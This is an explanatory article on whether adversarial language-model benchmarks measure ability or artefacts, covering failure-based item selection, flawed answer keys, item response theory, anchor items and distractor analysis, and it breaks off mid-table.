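# Do adversarial benchmarks written by models measure ability or trickery?

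## How a benchmark is built to make models fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. An adversarial benchmark uses questions that were written or picked because existing models get them wrong. People used to do all of the writing and picking, but language models now do part of it, so a model's score can depend on another model's questions. A low score may mean that the model lacks some ability, that the questions are bad, or that they suit the habits of some models better than those of others.

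In an invented multiple-choice question, a night train leaves at 11:50 p.m. for a three-hour journey, and the clocks go back one hour at 2 a.m. Does the station clock show 12:50, 1:50, 2:50 or 3:50 a.m. when the train arrives? If the test marks a strong language model's answer wrong, there are at least four possible explanations.

The question may simply be hard. To reach the correct answer, 1:50, the model has to count to 2 a.m., set the clock back and keep counting. This one didn't set the clock back, so it chose 2:50. The question may also be ambiguous, because it doesn't say whether the clocks change at the destination too. If they don't, 2:50 is right. Or the answer sheet may be wrong. If the writer moved the clock forward by mistake and recorded 3:50, a model that answered 1:50 would lose the mark. Finally, the writer may put a clock change in every journey puzzle. Models trained on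 similar text would then check for one, while others would treat the remark about the clocks as irrelevant, and the gap between their scores would have little to do with arithmetic.

Most of the terms for sorting these cases come from test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with exams. An item is one test question together with its key, the answer counted as correct, and its options if it is multiple choice. The wrong options are distractors. The person or model that writes the item is the setter, which papers also call the designer, author or generator. An adversarial item is one written or selected because models fail it or probably will, and the target model is the one it is meant to defeat. To judge items, researchers collect answers from a panel of models and enter them in a response matrix, with one row per model, one column per item, a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong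 one. The train puzzle is one column, and a single 0 in that column is consistent with all four explanations.

An item is flawed if it is ambiguous, unanswerable or wrongly keyed. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe an ambiguous item from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. It asks for the lowest energy of a textbook model of a magnet, to three decimals, without stating which of two common conventions for the spins applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert repaired the item by writing the formula out. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong keys most often to the way a test was constructed, where an answer counts as correct because it satisfies a construction rule although another answer is better. Other wrong keys come in unnoticed from an older dataset that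 the new one reuses. Even a sound item can produce a false failure if it is graded wrongly. Ansari and colleagues found an automatic grader that gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key read √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

A setter's quirk is harder to spot because the items can be well posed. It is a regularity in one setter's items that helps or hurts test takers but isn't part of the ability being tested. Something similar appeared in bAbI, a set of short deduction puzzles about which animal fears which. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports a factor analysis, which groups items by the pattern of models that get them right. The puzzles fell into three groups that matched the answer word almost exactly: sheep in one, wolf in another, and mouse and cat in the third. The scores therefore partly reflected how readily a model answered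 "wolf".

### Three ways to build one

The easiest way is to filter an existing pool of items. The builder runs one or more target models over the pool and keeps the items they get wrong, or throws out those they get right too easily, as the AFLite filter does for language tests. The clearest examples come from image recognition, where an item is a picture and its key is the label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) describes two. ImageNet-A started from web images that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong under ten different crops, and ImageNet-Hard kept images that the model CLIP got wrong in every one of 324 zoomed crops. Filtering adds no new items, so mistakes in the pool carry over into the benchmark.

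People can also write new items against a live model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presents a platform where the writer sees the target model's answer at once and tries to find an example that the model gets wrong but another person would get right. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model. Over the first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of all examples were confirmed model errors. Writers built ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing inference, in the same way. The best-known recent case is *Humanity's Last Exam*, or HLE (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions from academics and other experts. The organisers rejected any submission that current models could answer and sent the rest through two stages of review. Kiela and colleagues warned that items written against a single model may fit that model too closely, and recommended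 using several models of different designs as targets.

Models can also write the questions for other models. A researcher gives one model a topic and tells it to write something difficult, other models answer, and an automatic check, often by another model, removes questions that look ill posed. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used up to eight models to write questions, and *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models set mathematics problems for one another. This is the fastest way to get new questions, and it can produce a score without anyone having read them.

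Builders design benchmarks that models fail because ordinary tests saturate. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, saturated in less than a year, and by early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test that had once been hard for them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to its observed ceiling and the differences between them are too small to tell from noise. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio *R*, then compute an index, exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. Their standard error treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n* items. On a test of 400 items where the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 94%, *R* is about 0.29 and the index about 0.92, which falls in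 their highest band. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined showed saturation.

Including items that strong models fail lowers scores and leaves room for improvement, but this alone does not restore the gaps between models. If all the leading models score 8%, the test ranks them no better than one on which they all score 96%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation.

### Why selecting on failure collects flawed items

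The questions that a strong model still gets wrong are an unrepresentative sample of any test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed models' errors by hand and found that most of them came from mislabelled or otherwise flawed questions on most of the supposedly saturated benchmarks they cleaned. This is to be expected, because as a model gets more of the sound questions right, the flawed ones make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

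Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate items, of which 5% are flawed. The target model fails 60% of the flawed items and 10% of the sound ones, and the builder keeps every item the model fails. The new test then has 30 flawed items and 95 sound ones, so 24% of it is flawed, nearly five times the share in the pool. If the builder uses a stronger target that fails only 2% of sound items, the test has just 19 sound items. It still has 30 flawed ones, because greater ability doesn't help a model match a wrong answer key, so about 61% of the test is flawed.

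| Out of 1,000 candidates | Target fails 10% of sound items | Target fails 2% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items kept (of 50) | 30 | 30 |
| Sound items kept (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| Flawed share of the test | 24% | 61% |
| Flawed share after a filter that catches 80% of the flaws | 6% | 24% |

In general, the flawed share of what the builder keeps is π*c*/*k*, where π is the flawed share of the pool, *c* is the chance that the target fails a flawed item, and *k* is the share of all candidates that it fails. Guo uses the same relation for images. In the pool, the odds of flawed to sound items are 1 to 19. Selection multiplies these odds by the ratio of the target's failure rate on flawed items to its failure rate on sound ones. This ratio is 6 for the weaker target and 30 for the stronger, which gives odds of 6 to 19 and 30 to 19. The ratio grows as targets improve on sound items,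 unless they also get better at passing flawed ones.

The numbers are made up, and each carries an assumption. Five per cent is a moderate guess for the share of flawed items in the pool. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels across ten widely used test sets, and a later human relabelling that Guo relies on puts the figure for ImageNet's validation images at 11.1%. A model told to write very hard items could well produce more errors. The 60% failure rate on flawed items also has some support, as individual ImageNet classifiers in Guo's data missed a median of 53% of the wrongly labelled images. Using the same rate for both targets is a simplification. A stronger model may guess better which reading an ambiguous item intends, which would lower the rate. But it should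 fail almost every item with a wrong key, and if every flaw were a wrong key, the 61% would become 72%.

The calculation also assumes a single target with a single attempt. Builders often require several models to fail, hoping to find items that are hard for everyone. If two targets like the weaker one must both fail, and their failures are independent, the ratio of 6 becomes 36 and the flawed share rises from 24% to 65%. Real models share many of their failures, so the flawed share should rise less than that, but it does rise. When Guo kept the ImageNet images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, 28% had a wrong label. The share was 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of the images in this last set were the kind that a search for hard images is meant to find, which is a correctly labelled picture of a single object in which no model recognised anything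 that was there.

Ansari and colleagues provide evidence from text rather than pictures. They had physicists examine 98 HLE physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed at every attempt. The question or its answer key was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a right answer in 4, and the model had got the physics wrong in 8. HLE had already excluded every question that earlier models could answer, so these 98 had been selected twice for model failure, the second time with a much stronger model.

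Reviewing items for validity can lower the share that are flawed. Suppose reviewers remove 80% of the flawed items and no sound ones. The flawed share then falls from 24% to 6%, about where the pool began, with the weaker target, and from 61% to 24% with the stronger one. To get back to 5% with the stronger target, reviewers would have to catch 29 of the 30 flawed items. Reviewers therefore need to be more accurate as the target improves, and the items also become harder to review.

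Both halves of this hold in practice. After the filtering, people picked out clear, single-object images for ImageNet-A, and a blind relabelling of a sample for Guo's study found about 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself. That figure is rough, because the single annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images. For ImageNet-Hard, 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed, but 32% of the images taken from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers. HLE had expert reviewers, yet *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of its 2,500 items as they stood. Another 1,143 needed repairs to the question, the answer or the worked solution, and the study could not settle the remaining 689.

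Bad labels accounted for a good deal of the failure, but the images with confirmed labels were still hard. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models scored 22% on the full set and 44% on the 444 images whose labels two separate relabellings had confirmed.

### What counts as measuring ability

Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures the attribute it names. For single adversarial items, a narrower definition is more useful. Here, an item measures ability if it separates stronger from weaker models, it is well posed, and its difficulty does not depend on who set it. An item that fails any of these conditions counts as trickery, even if no one meant it to trick models.

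Evidence about which models are stronger has to come from outside the adversarial test, for instance from anchor items, which are ordinary items on the same subject that nobody selected for making models fail. Otherwise the reasoning is circular. If 61% of a test is flawed, the top models may be those whose answers happen to match its wrong answer keys. Another item with a wrong key will then look excellent because the top models' answers match that key too.

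We can use Zhai and colleagues' standard for a "well posed" question. The question must contain enough information to determine a unique answer, any assumption it leaves unstated must be standard in the field, and the answer key must be correct, including its units and equivalent forms. A question is independent of its setter if models of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whether or not they are related to the model that wrote it, and if the same models would do poorly on a different setter's test of the same skill.

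A problem can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so each needs its own check. A well-posed problem that no model can solve does not distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. An ambiguous problem may distinguish them very well if the stronger models are better at guessing what the setter meant. Even a well-posed problem that does distinguish them can favour models related to the setter. For the train puzzle, the checks would be whether models that are good at other clock arithmetic get it right more often, whether careful people agree on a single answer, and whether the same models still fail when a different setter writes the puzzle.

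## Testing whether an item separates stronger from weaker models

If the train puzzle measures clock arithmetic, models that are better at clock arithmetic should solve it more often. Test theory offers two ways to check this. Item response theory (IRT) fits a curve to each item that shows how the chance of a right answer changes with ability. Classical test theory, which is older, correlates scores on the item with scores on the rest of the test. Both methods need only the response matrix, so they are easy to apply. But both treat a model as strong if it does well on the test as a whole, which is a problem when the test mostly rewards a trick.

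### The success curve of an item

Psychometricians, who study how tests work, call this curve the item characteristic curve. It usually has the S shape of the logistic function. The three common formulas for it differ in how many numbers they use to describe an item. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, trace the simplest to a book Georg Rasch published in 1960.

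| Formula | Chance that a model of ability θ gets the item right |
|---|---|
| One-parameter (1PL, or Rasch) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))) |
| Two-parameter (2PL) | 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))) |
| Three-parameter (3PL) | *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))) |

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the model taking the test, and exp is the exponential function. The difficulty *b* is measured on the same scale as θ, and the two enter the formulas only through their difference. In the one- and two-parameter formulas, a model whose ability equals *b* has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Under the Rasch formula, a model one unit above *b* has a 73% chance, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance.

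The discrimination *a* sets the steepness of the curve. In the two-parameter formula, the slope at *b* is *a*/4. With *a* = 3, a model one unit above *b* has a 95% chance of success, and a model one unit below has a 5% chance. The stronger model succeeds and the weaker one fails about nine times out of ten, compared with about half the time when *a* = 1. With *a* = 0, the curve is flat and ability makes no difference. A negative *a* means stronger models do worse.

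The guessing floor *c* is the chance that a very weak model still gets the item right. Blind guessing among four options gives 0.25, which raises the chance at *b* to 62.5% and makes the curve a quarter less steep. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) leaves the floor out for video games, where a random player scores badly. A floor of 0.25 may be too high for adversarial multiple-choice items. If most weak models forget the clock change and pick 2:50, they will get the train puzzle right less often than blind guessers would.

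The curve also determines how much we can learn about a model's ability from one answer. In the two-parameter case, an item's information at ability θ is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer at θ. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the items' total information. Sixteen items with *a* = 1, each at the model's own level, give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5. Two items at that level with *a* = 3 give a total of 4.5 and a slightly smaller standard error, about 0.47.

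| Distance between θ and *b* | Information if *a* = 1 | Information if *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A steep item is very informative near its difficulty but almost useless two units away, where the flatter item gives nearly five times as much information. This matters for adversarial tests because their builders choose items that strong models fail. If the leading models have a 2% chance of answering an item with *a* = 1 correctly, its information at their ability level is about 0.02. About 13 such items give as much information as one item with the same slope that those models have a 50% chance of answering correctly.

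### Estimating ability and difficulty together

We don't know the models' abilities or the items' curves in advance, but if we knew either, we could estimate the other from the answers. Birnbaum's method, which Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe, starts with a rough ability for each model, such as its number of right answers, and fits the item curves to those abilities. It then uses the curves to find the ability that makes each model's answers most probable, and repeats both steps until the fit is good enough. The aim is to maximise the probability of the whole response matrix, which is the product of *p* for every 1 and 1 − *p* for every 0.

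A common variant, marginal maximum likelihood, treats the abilities as draws from a normal distribution and averages over them while fitting the items. Each model gets an ability estimate afterwards. The assumed distribution also fixes the scale. The answers alone can't do this, because adding 5 to every θ and every *b* leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged for every model and item.

This is harder with language models because there are many items and few test takers. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used answers from only 12 models to 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks. It used two neural networks to fit a four-parameter formula, which adds a ceiling below 100% for items that even the best models sometimes miss. One network takes a model's identity and returns its ability, and the other takes an item's identity and returns its four parameters. The method predicted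 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% for ordinary maximum likelihood.

Better prediction doesn't make a single item's parameters reliable, because all four are estimated from only 12 answers. Twelve binary answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so many of the 41,871 items must share a pattern, and the network can't distinguish those items. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by refitting random subsets of the items, and the new discriminations correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.82. But every refit used answers from the same 12 models, so the check doesn't show whether 12 different models would produce similar discriminations.

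Zhou and colleagues attribute the low ceiling parameters in two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, to vague or underspecified questions. But if the best models in the panel all fail an item, either a low ceiling or a difficulty far above their ability could explain the failures, so the response matrix can't separate a flawed item from a very hard one.

Their most useful result is that the choice of items can affect how a test ranks strong models. When they kept the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination, the strong models all got the same score. Those items separated the strong models from four weak ones, which had been included on purpose, but not from each other. They also tried the 1,000 items with the most information, and compared the resulting ranking of the strong models with public leaderboards based on human preferences. About 95% of pairs came out in the same order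 (Kendall's τ of 0.90), against 62% for the full set of items. There were fewer than ten strong models and human preference is only a rough measure of ability, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the contrast fits the formula. A high *a* shows that an item separates models somewhere on the scale, but that may be far below the models of interest.

### The correlation with the rest of the test

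The classical check is the corrected item-total correlation, which doesn't require a curve. For each item, a model's rest score is its total score on all the other items. The check correlates the models' rest scores with their scores on the item, which are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Corrected" means that the total leaves out the item itself, which would otherwise correlate with its own contribution.

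Suppose ten models have rest scores from 1 to 10, and three items each have a 30% success rate.

| Rest scores of the models that solve the item | Their average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 9.0 | 0.80 |
| 2, 5, 9 | 5.3 | −0.04 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | −0.80 |

These items would count as equally hard on a leaderboard, but their correlations differ. Models that solve one of them tend to do well on other items, while success on another is unrelated to success elsewhere. The item that only the bottom three models solve has a negative correlation. A wrong answer key could produce that last pattern, because strong models would give the true answer and be marked wrong. A correlation of 0.80 is the highest possible here, since no other three models have a higher average. The maximum is lower still for items with very low success rates, so a single cut-off for all items makes hard items more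 likely to fail.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies this check to 567 items from MMLU with 66 models. It also sorts the models into six equal groups by their score on the rest of the benchmark and plots each group's success rate on each item. For an item with a correlation of 0.84, the success rate rises with that score. For items with correlations near or below zero, some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on the item. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, had a smaller share of weakly discriminating items, but some remained despite expert review.

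Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that no item should correlate negatively with the total score if one ability drives the whole test, the chance of success on each item rises with that ability, and answers are otherwise independent. This is because the item score and the total both rise with the same ability, so they can't be negatively correlated. If an item's correlation is more negative than chance allows, at least one of the assumptions fails for that item.

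The researchers tested this on nine benchmarks. They ranked the items by a related measure, each item's average correlation with the other items, and had reviewers examine the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 were flawed. One flawed item, from a safety benchmark, asked for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks. The 84% figure should be compared with how common flaws are among all items. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid as graded, nearly all because the automatic grader rejected right answers in an unexpected format.

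### What a small panel cannot settle

If every model fails an item, or every model passes it, the results for that item don't vary. The correlation is then zero divided by zero, and the two-parameter fit pushes *b* towards infinity and leaves *a* undetermined. Researchers usually drop such items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with 5,255 items and 192 models. Removing items without variation or without answers left 5,067. An adversarial test can lose far more. If ten models each have an 8% chance of passing each item and fail independently, all ten will fail about 43% of the items. These items look hardest, but the models' results give no evidence that the items measure anything.

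The item that only the top three models solve splits the models perfectly and has the best possible correlation, but its discrimination has no finite estimate, because the curve fits better the steeper it gets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much of an item's apparent discrimination is due to chance. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination using the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination. With a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely, they kept 68%.

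The correlation is just as noisy in a small panel. If an item is unrelated to ability, the correlation's standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 1) with *n* models, or 0.33 with ten. Out of 1,000 such items tested on ten models, around 70 would show a correlation above 0.5 by chance. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models, which lowers the standard error to between 0.11 and 0.13.

These figures hold only if the models are independent test takers, and many aren't. Developers release the same model in several sizes and versions, and different companies train on similar text. If ten models are five pairs of near-copies, the standard error is closer to 0.5. In *Fantastic Bugs*, flaw detection improved as the researchers added models from more organisations, and they advise using at least ten. Estimates from large panels may be less sensitive to similarities between models. *AI Evaluation Should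 Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that estimates for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, based on 122 models, stayed fairly stable when the researchers removed one developer's models at a time.

The range of abilities in the panel matters as much as its size. Tristan Lopez, of the Mexican testing centre CENEVAL, points out that a classical discrimination index falls when the sample is narrow or poorly matched to the item, so it describes the sample as well as the item. For example, the item that only the top three models solve would have no correlation in a panel of just those three, or just the other seven, because every model would get the same result. A panel of only frontier models may therefore make sound items look useless.

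The Rasch formula has fewer numbers to estimate, but it gives every item the same discrimination, so it can't measure whether one item discriminates better than another. It can only show that an item's answers fit the formula badly. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, rejected the formula because the discrimination of safety items varies widely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks, although the Rasch formula did better on seven of them under the BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, compared the formulas on 22 datasets with 172 models. The two- and three-parameter versions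 predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch formula did, probably because there were too few test takers. These findings are compatible, because items can differ a great deal in discrimination even when there are too few data to estimate the differences item by item.

### When the test mostly measures a trick

Testing more models would solve most of these problems, but not the main one, which is that an item's discrimination depends on what the test mostly measures. Suppose a setter always assumes a clock change, even in puzzles that don't mention one. Knowing this habit is the trick, and clock arithmetic is the skill. Of ten items, eight need only the trick and two need only the skill. Of four models, one has both the trick and the skill, one has only the trick, one has only the skill, and one has neither.

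| Model | Has the skill | Knows the trick | Trick items solved (of 8) | Skill items solved (of 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| B | yes | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | no | yes | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| D | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a trick item that models A and C solve, the scores on the other nine items are 9 for A, 2 for B, 7 for C and 0 for D. The correlation between solving the item and the score on the other nine is 0.96. Models A and B solve each skill item, and the scores on the other nine are then 9, 1, 8 and 0. This gives a correlation of 0.12, which comes entirely from the other skill item.

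A routine audit would keep the trick items and flag the skill items as defective. If the builder deletes the two skill items, each trick item correlates perfectly with the other seven. The test then looks flawless but no longer measures clock arithmetic. Keeping only the most discriminating items would have the same effect. Adding more models in the same proportions would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

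Masters (1988), in *Item Discrimination*, warned that very high discrimination can be a symptom of a second, unwanted quality that correlates with the intended one, and that treating the most discriminating items as the best encourages the problem. Masters (1993), in *Undesirable Item Discrimination*, describes an item in a German test that discriminated unusually well because it put Dutch students at a disadvantage unrelated to their German. The analyst deleted it. Masters recommends investigating items with unusually high discrimination as well as those with unusually low.

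Language models can also get benchmark questions right by favouring certain answer options. In the MMLU subjects that Truong and colleagues reviewed for *Fantastic Bugs*, many models favoured "All of the above" whenever it appeared. Outside econometrics it was usually the right answer, so models did unusually well on some of the harder questions. Truong and colleagues also prove that when a test measures several abilities, two items that depend on different ones can be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated without either being flawed.

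### Repairing the check with anchor items

The simplest repair is to compare each adversarial item with a separate test instead of with the adversarial test itself. Suppose the four models also answer ten anchor items, which are ordinary clock problems that need only the skill. A and B score 10 on them, and C and D score 0. Each skill item now correlates 1.00 with the anchor score, and each trick item correlates 0.

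Real anchors will be less clean, but they don't have to be perfect. If three of the ten anchors also depended on the trick, the skill items would still correlate 0.92 with the anchor score, and the trick items 0.39. It helps if the anchors come from several sources, and especially if none come from the setter of the adversarial items, whose habits might appear in both. The calculation should exclude the target model, because it failed every item by construction. If the ten models from the earlier example have anchor scores from 1 to 10 and the best one was the target, its forced failure on the item that the top three would otherwise solve lowers that item's correlation with the anchor score from 0.80 to 0.52.

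Anchors alone won't reveal a trick that stronger models tend to know. Suppose that of ten models, four have both the skill and the trick, four have neither, one has only the skill and one has only the trick. Each trick item then correlates 0.60 with the anchor score, which would pass most audits. Comparing models with the same anchor score reveals the problem. Of the five that have the skill, four solve all eight trick items and one fails all eight. If only ability at clock arithmetic mattered, different models among those equally able would fail from item to item. Only two models provide the evidence in this example, so a real audit would need a much larger panel. Psychometricians also look for differential item functioning by comparing groups, such as model families, at the same anchor score. The metric AdvScore fits success curves to people's answers as well as models'.

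A multidimensional model estimates the second quality directly. Each test taker gets two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each item gets two discriminations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and an easiness, *d*. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *d*))). With enough test takers like the models above, the fit would link the trick items to one ability and the skill items to the other. But it wouldn't identify which ability is which, and the researcher could rotate the two axes without changing any predictions. Anchor items remove this ambiguity too. If the researcher requires them to depend on θ₁ alone, *a*₁ measures how strongly each adversarial item depends on the skill, and *a*₂ measures how strongly it depends on something else.

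### How many abilities real benchmarks measure

One ability per model may be enough. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that assuming a single ability may suit language models better than people, because language models all start by learning to predict internet text. The results from 22 datasets in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* partly support this. A fit with one ability per model across all the datasets gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 83% of the time on held-out answers. Separate abilities for each dataset raised this only to 87%. But much of that accuracy came from estimating how hard each question was, and a fit can predict most answers well while missing a trick that affects a small share of the items.

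Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption directly. Their eight benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, harmless requests that it should answer, and questions that invite false answers. The correct response is the safe, helpful or truthful one, so the "abilities" partly reflect how a model tends to behave. They first fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. Then they used the 134 models with complete scores to look for fewer factors underlying those estimates.

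One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". They also fitted multidimensional statistical models directly to the items. Fits with one ability were again much worse than fits with two. BIC was better with two abilities than with three, but predictions for held-out models kept improving up to four. The researchers regard at least two abilities as well established and the third as less certain. The number would be hard to determine more precisely, because the direct fits had up to about 25,000 parameters and data from only 134 models.

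The same data contain a real case like the four-model example. Models score well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful, so models that refuse a lot do well on the first and badly on the second. When the researchers fitted a single ability to all the items together, HarmBench items loaded on it at +0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard items at −0.64. An audit of the pooled test would flag a large part of OR-Bench-Hard's 1,318 items because models with higher fitted ability tend to do worse on them. Those items may be well written, but they measure something that most of the pool doesn't reward.

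*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 1,348 models to 5,761 items in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and reports a quirk of this kind. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 items with the answer "Yes" and 128 with the answer "No". A model called BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores, 49% and 51%, are almost the same, and neither is evidence of reasoning.

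The researchers extended the Rasch formula with one term for how well each model does on items with a given answer and another for the remaining differences between models and items. This let them rank the models with and without the answer term. A fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had almost the same number of right answers, 3,253 and 3,239. Without the answer term, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. DeepSeek's much higher rank is at least plausible, given the difference in size.

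A second experiment gives reason for caution about correcting for letter preferences. Luo and colleagues tested 18 models on items from four benchmarks and scored them in two ways, by the option letter that the model gave the highest probability and by the full text of the option. Scoring by text should depend less on a preference for certain letters. If removing the estimated letter effect brought the letter-based ranking closer to ability, it should also bring it closer to the text-based ranking, but for the 17 models in the main comparison, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.88. This doesn't prove that the correction made things worse, because the text-based ranking isn't a pure measure of ability either. But a model that is better at the task may also do better on items with certain answers, and adjusting for those answers can then remove some of the ability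 along with the quirk. Researchers need anchor items that don't share the quirk to find out whether this has happened.

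## What the wrong answers reveal

A response matrix of 1s and 0s doesn't show which wrong answer a model chose. Two models that miss the train puzzle both get a 0, even if one chose 2:50 because it forgot the clock change and the other picked 12:50 at random. Distractor analysis records which option each model chose. This is especially useful for adversarial items, because the leading models get most of them wrong, so most of the evidence is in their wrong answers.

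### Counting who chose what

The analysis starts by counting how many models chose each option. A distractor (wrong option) that nobody chooses only makes the item easier to guess, so classroom test writers expect a working one to attract about 5% of test takers. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) gives this rule, with an exception for questions that more than 90% of people get right. The rule needs a larger panel of models than many adversarial tests have. In a panel of 12, a distractor that attracts 5% of models in the long run has a 54% chance of going unchosen. With 60 models, the chance falls to 5%.

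Next, the researcher sorts the models by ability, preferably by their scores on anchor items, and counts the choices of stronger and weaker models separately. With a large panel, the researcher can form five or six ability groups and draw a line for each option showing the share of each group that chose it. In a good item, the key's line rises with ability and the distractors' lines fall, although some may rise first.

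The options should be in a different order for each model, because some models favour a particular position. *ADAGE* (2026), which tests reasoning by analogy in several languages, reports that the smallest Gemma 3 model chose option D about 90% of the time. If the order never changed, any distractor placed at D would look very attractive. Models with more than four billion parameters spread their answers almost evenly across the positions.

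Measuring a distractor's pull with a single model would take less compute. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) samples one model's answer to each question eight times and ranks nine distractors by how often they come up. Eight answers can't cover nine distractors, so at least one always scores zero, and often several tie at zero.

Song and Park instead used the probabilities a model gives to the option letters. They dropped the option the model chose, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1 and computed the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly and low when one option has nearly all of it. An item's entropy in one model was almost uncorrelated with its entropy in another. How a model divides probability among the options it didn't choose seems to depend mostly on that model, so this measure can't replace a count across a panel.

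### Four patterns in twelve models

Suppose six strong models and six weak ones, judged by their anchor scores, answer the train puzzle. If the item is sound, the counts might look like this.

| Sound item | Strong models | Weak models |
|---|---|---|
| 12:50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1:50 (key) | 5 | 1 |
| 2:50 | 1 | 3 |
| 3:50 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the six wrong answers come from weak models. The most common one, 2:50, results from leaving out the clock change, so the distractor works as intended.

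Now suppose the setter recorded 3:50 by mistake. The models see the same question and give the same answers, and only the key moves.

| Wrong key | Strong models | Weak models |
|---|---|---|
| 12:50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1:50 | 5 | 1 |
| 2:50 | 1 | 3 |
| 3:50 (key) | 0 | 1 |

The only model that gets the mark is a weak one, while five of the six strong models agree on the same "wrong" option.

In the third case the key is 1:50 again, but the models disagree about whether the clocks change at the destination too.

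| Ambiguous item | Strong models | Weak models |
|---|---|---|
| 12:50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1:50 (key) | 3 | 2 |
| 2:50 | 3 | 2 |
| 3:50 | 0 | 1 |

The strong models have ruled out the two silly options and split evenly between the other two. Real splits are often less even. If nearly all the strong models make the same assumption, the answer counts will look like those of a sound item if the setter shared that assumption, or of an item with the wrong answer marked correct if the setter didn't.

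A lure is a distractor that attracts strong models more than weak ones. We can create one by changing the puzzle so that the train leaves on Friday night and the clocks go back early on Sunday. The clock change no longer matters, so the correct answer is 2:50. A model that has seen many puzzles of this kind may subtract the hour anyway, while a weaker one only adds three hours to the departure time.

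| Lure | Strong models | Weak models |
|---|---|---|
| 12:50 | 0 | 1 |
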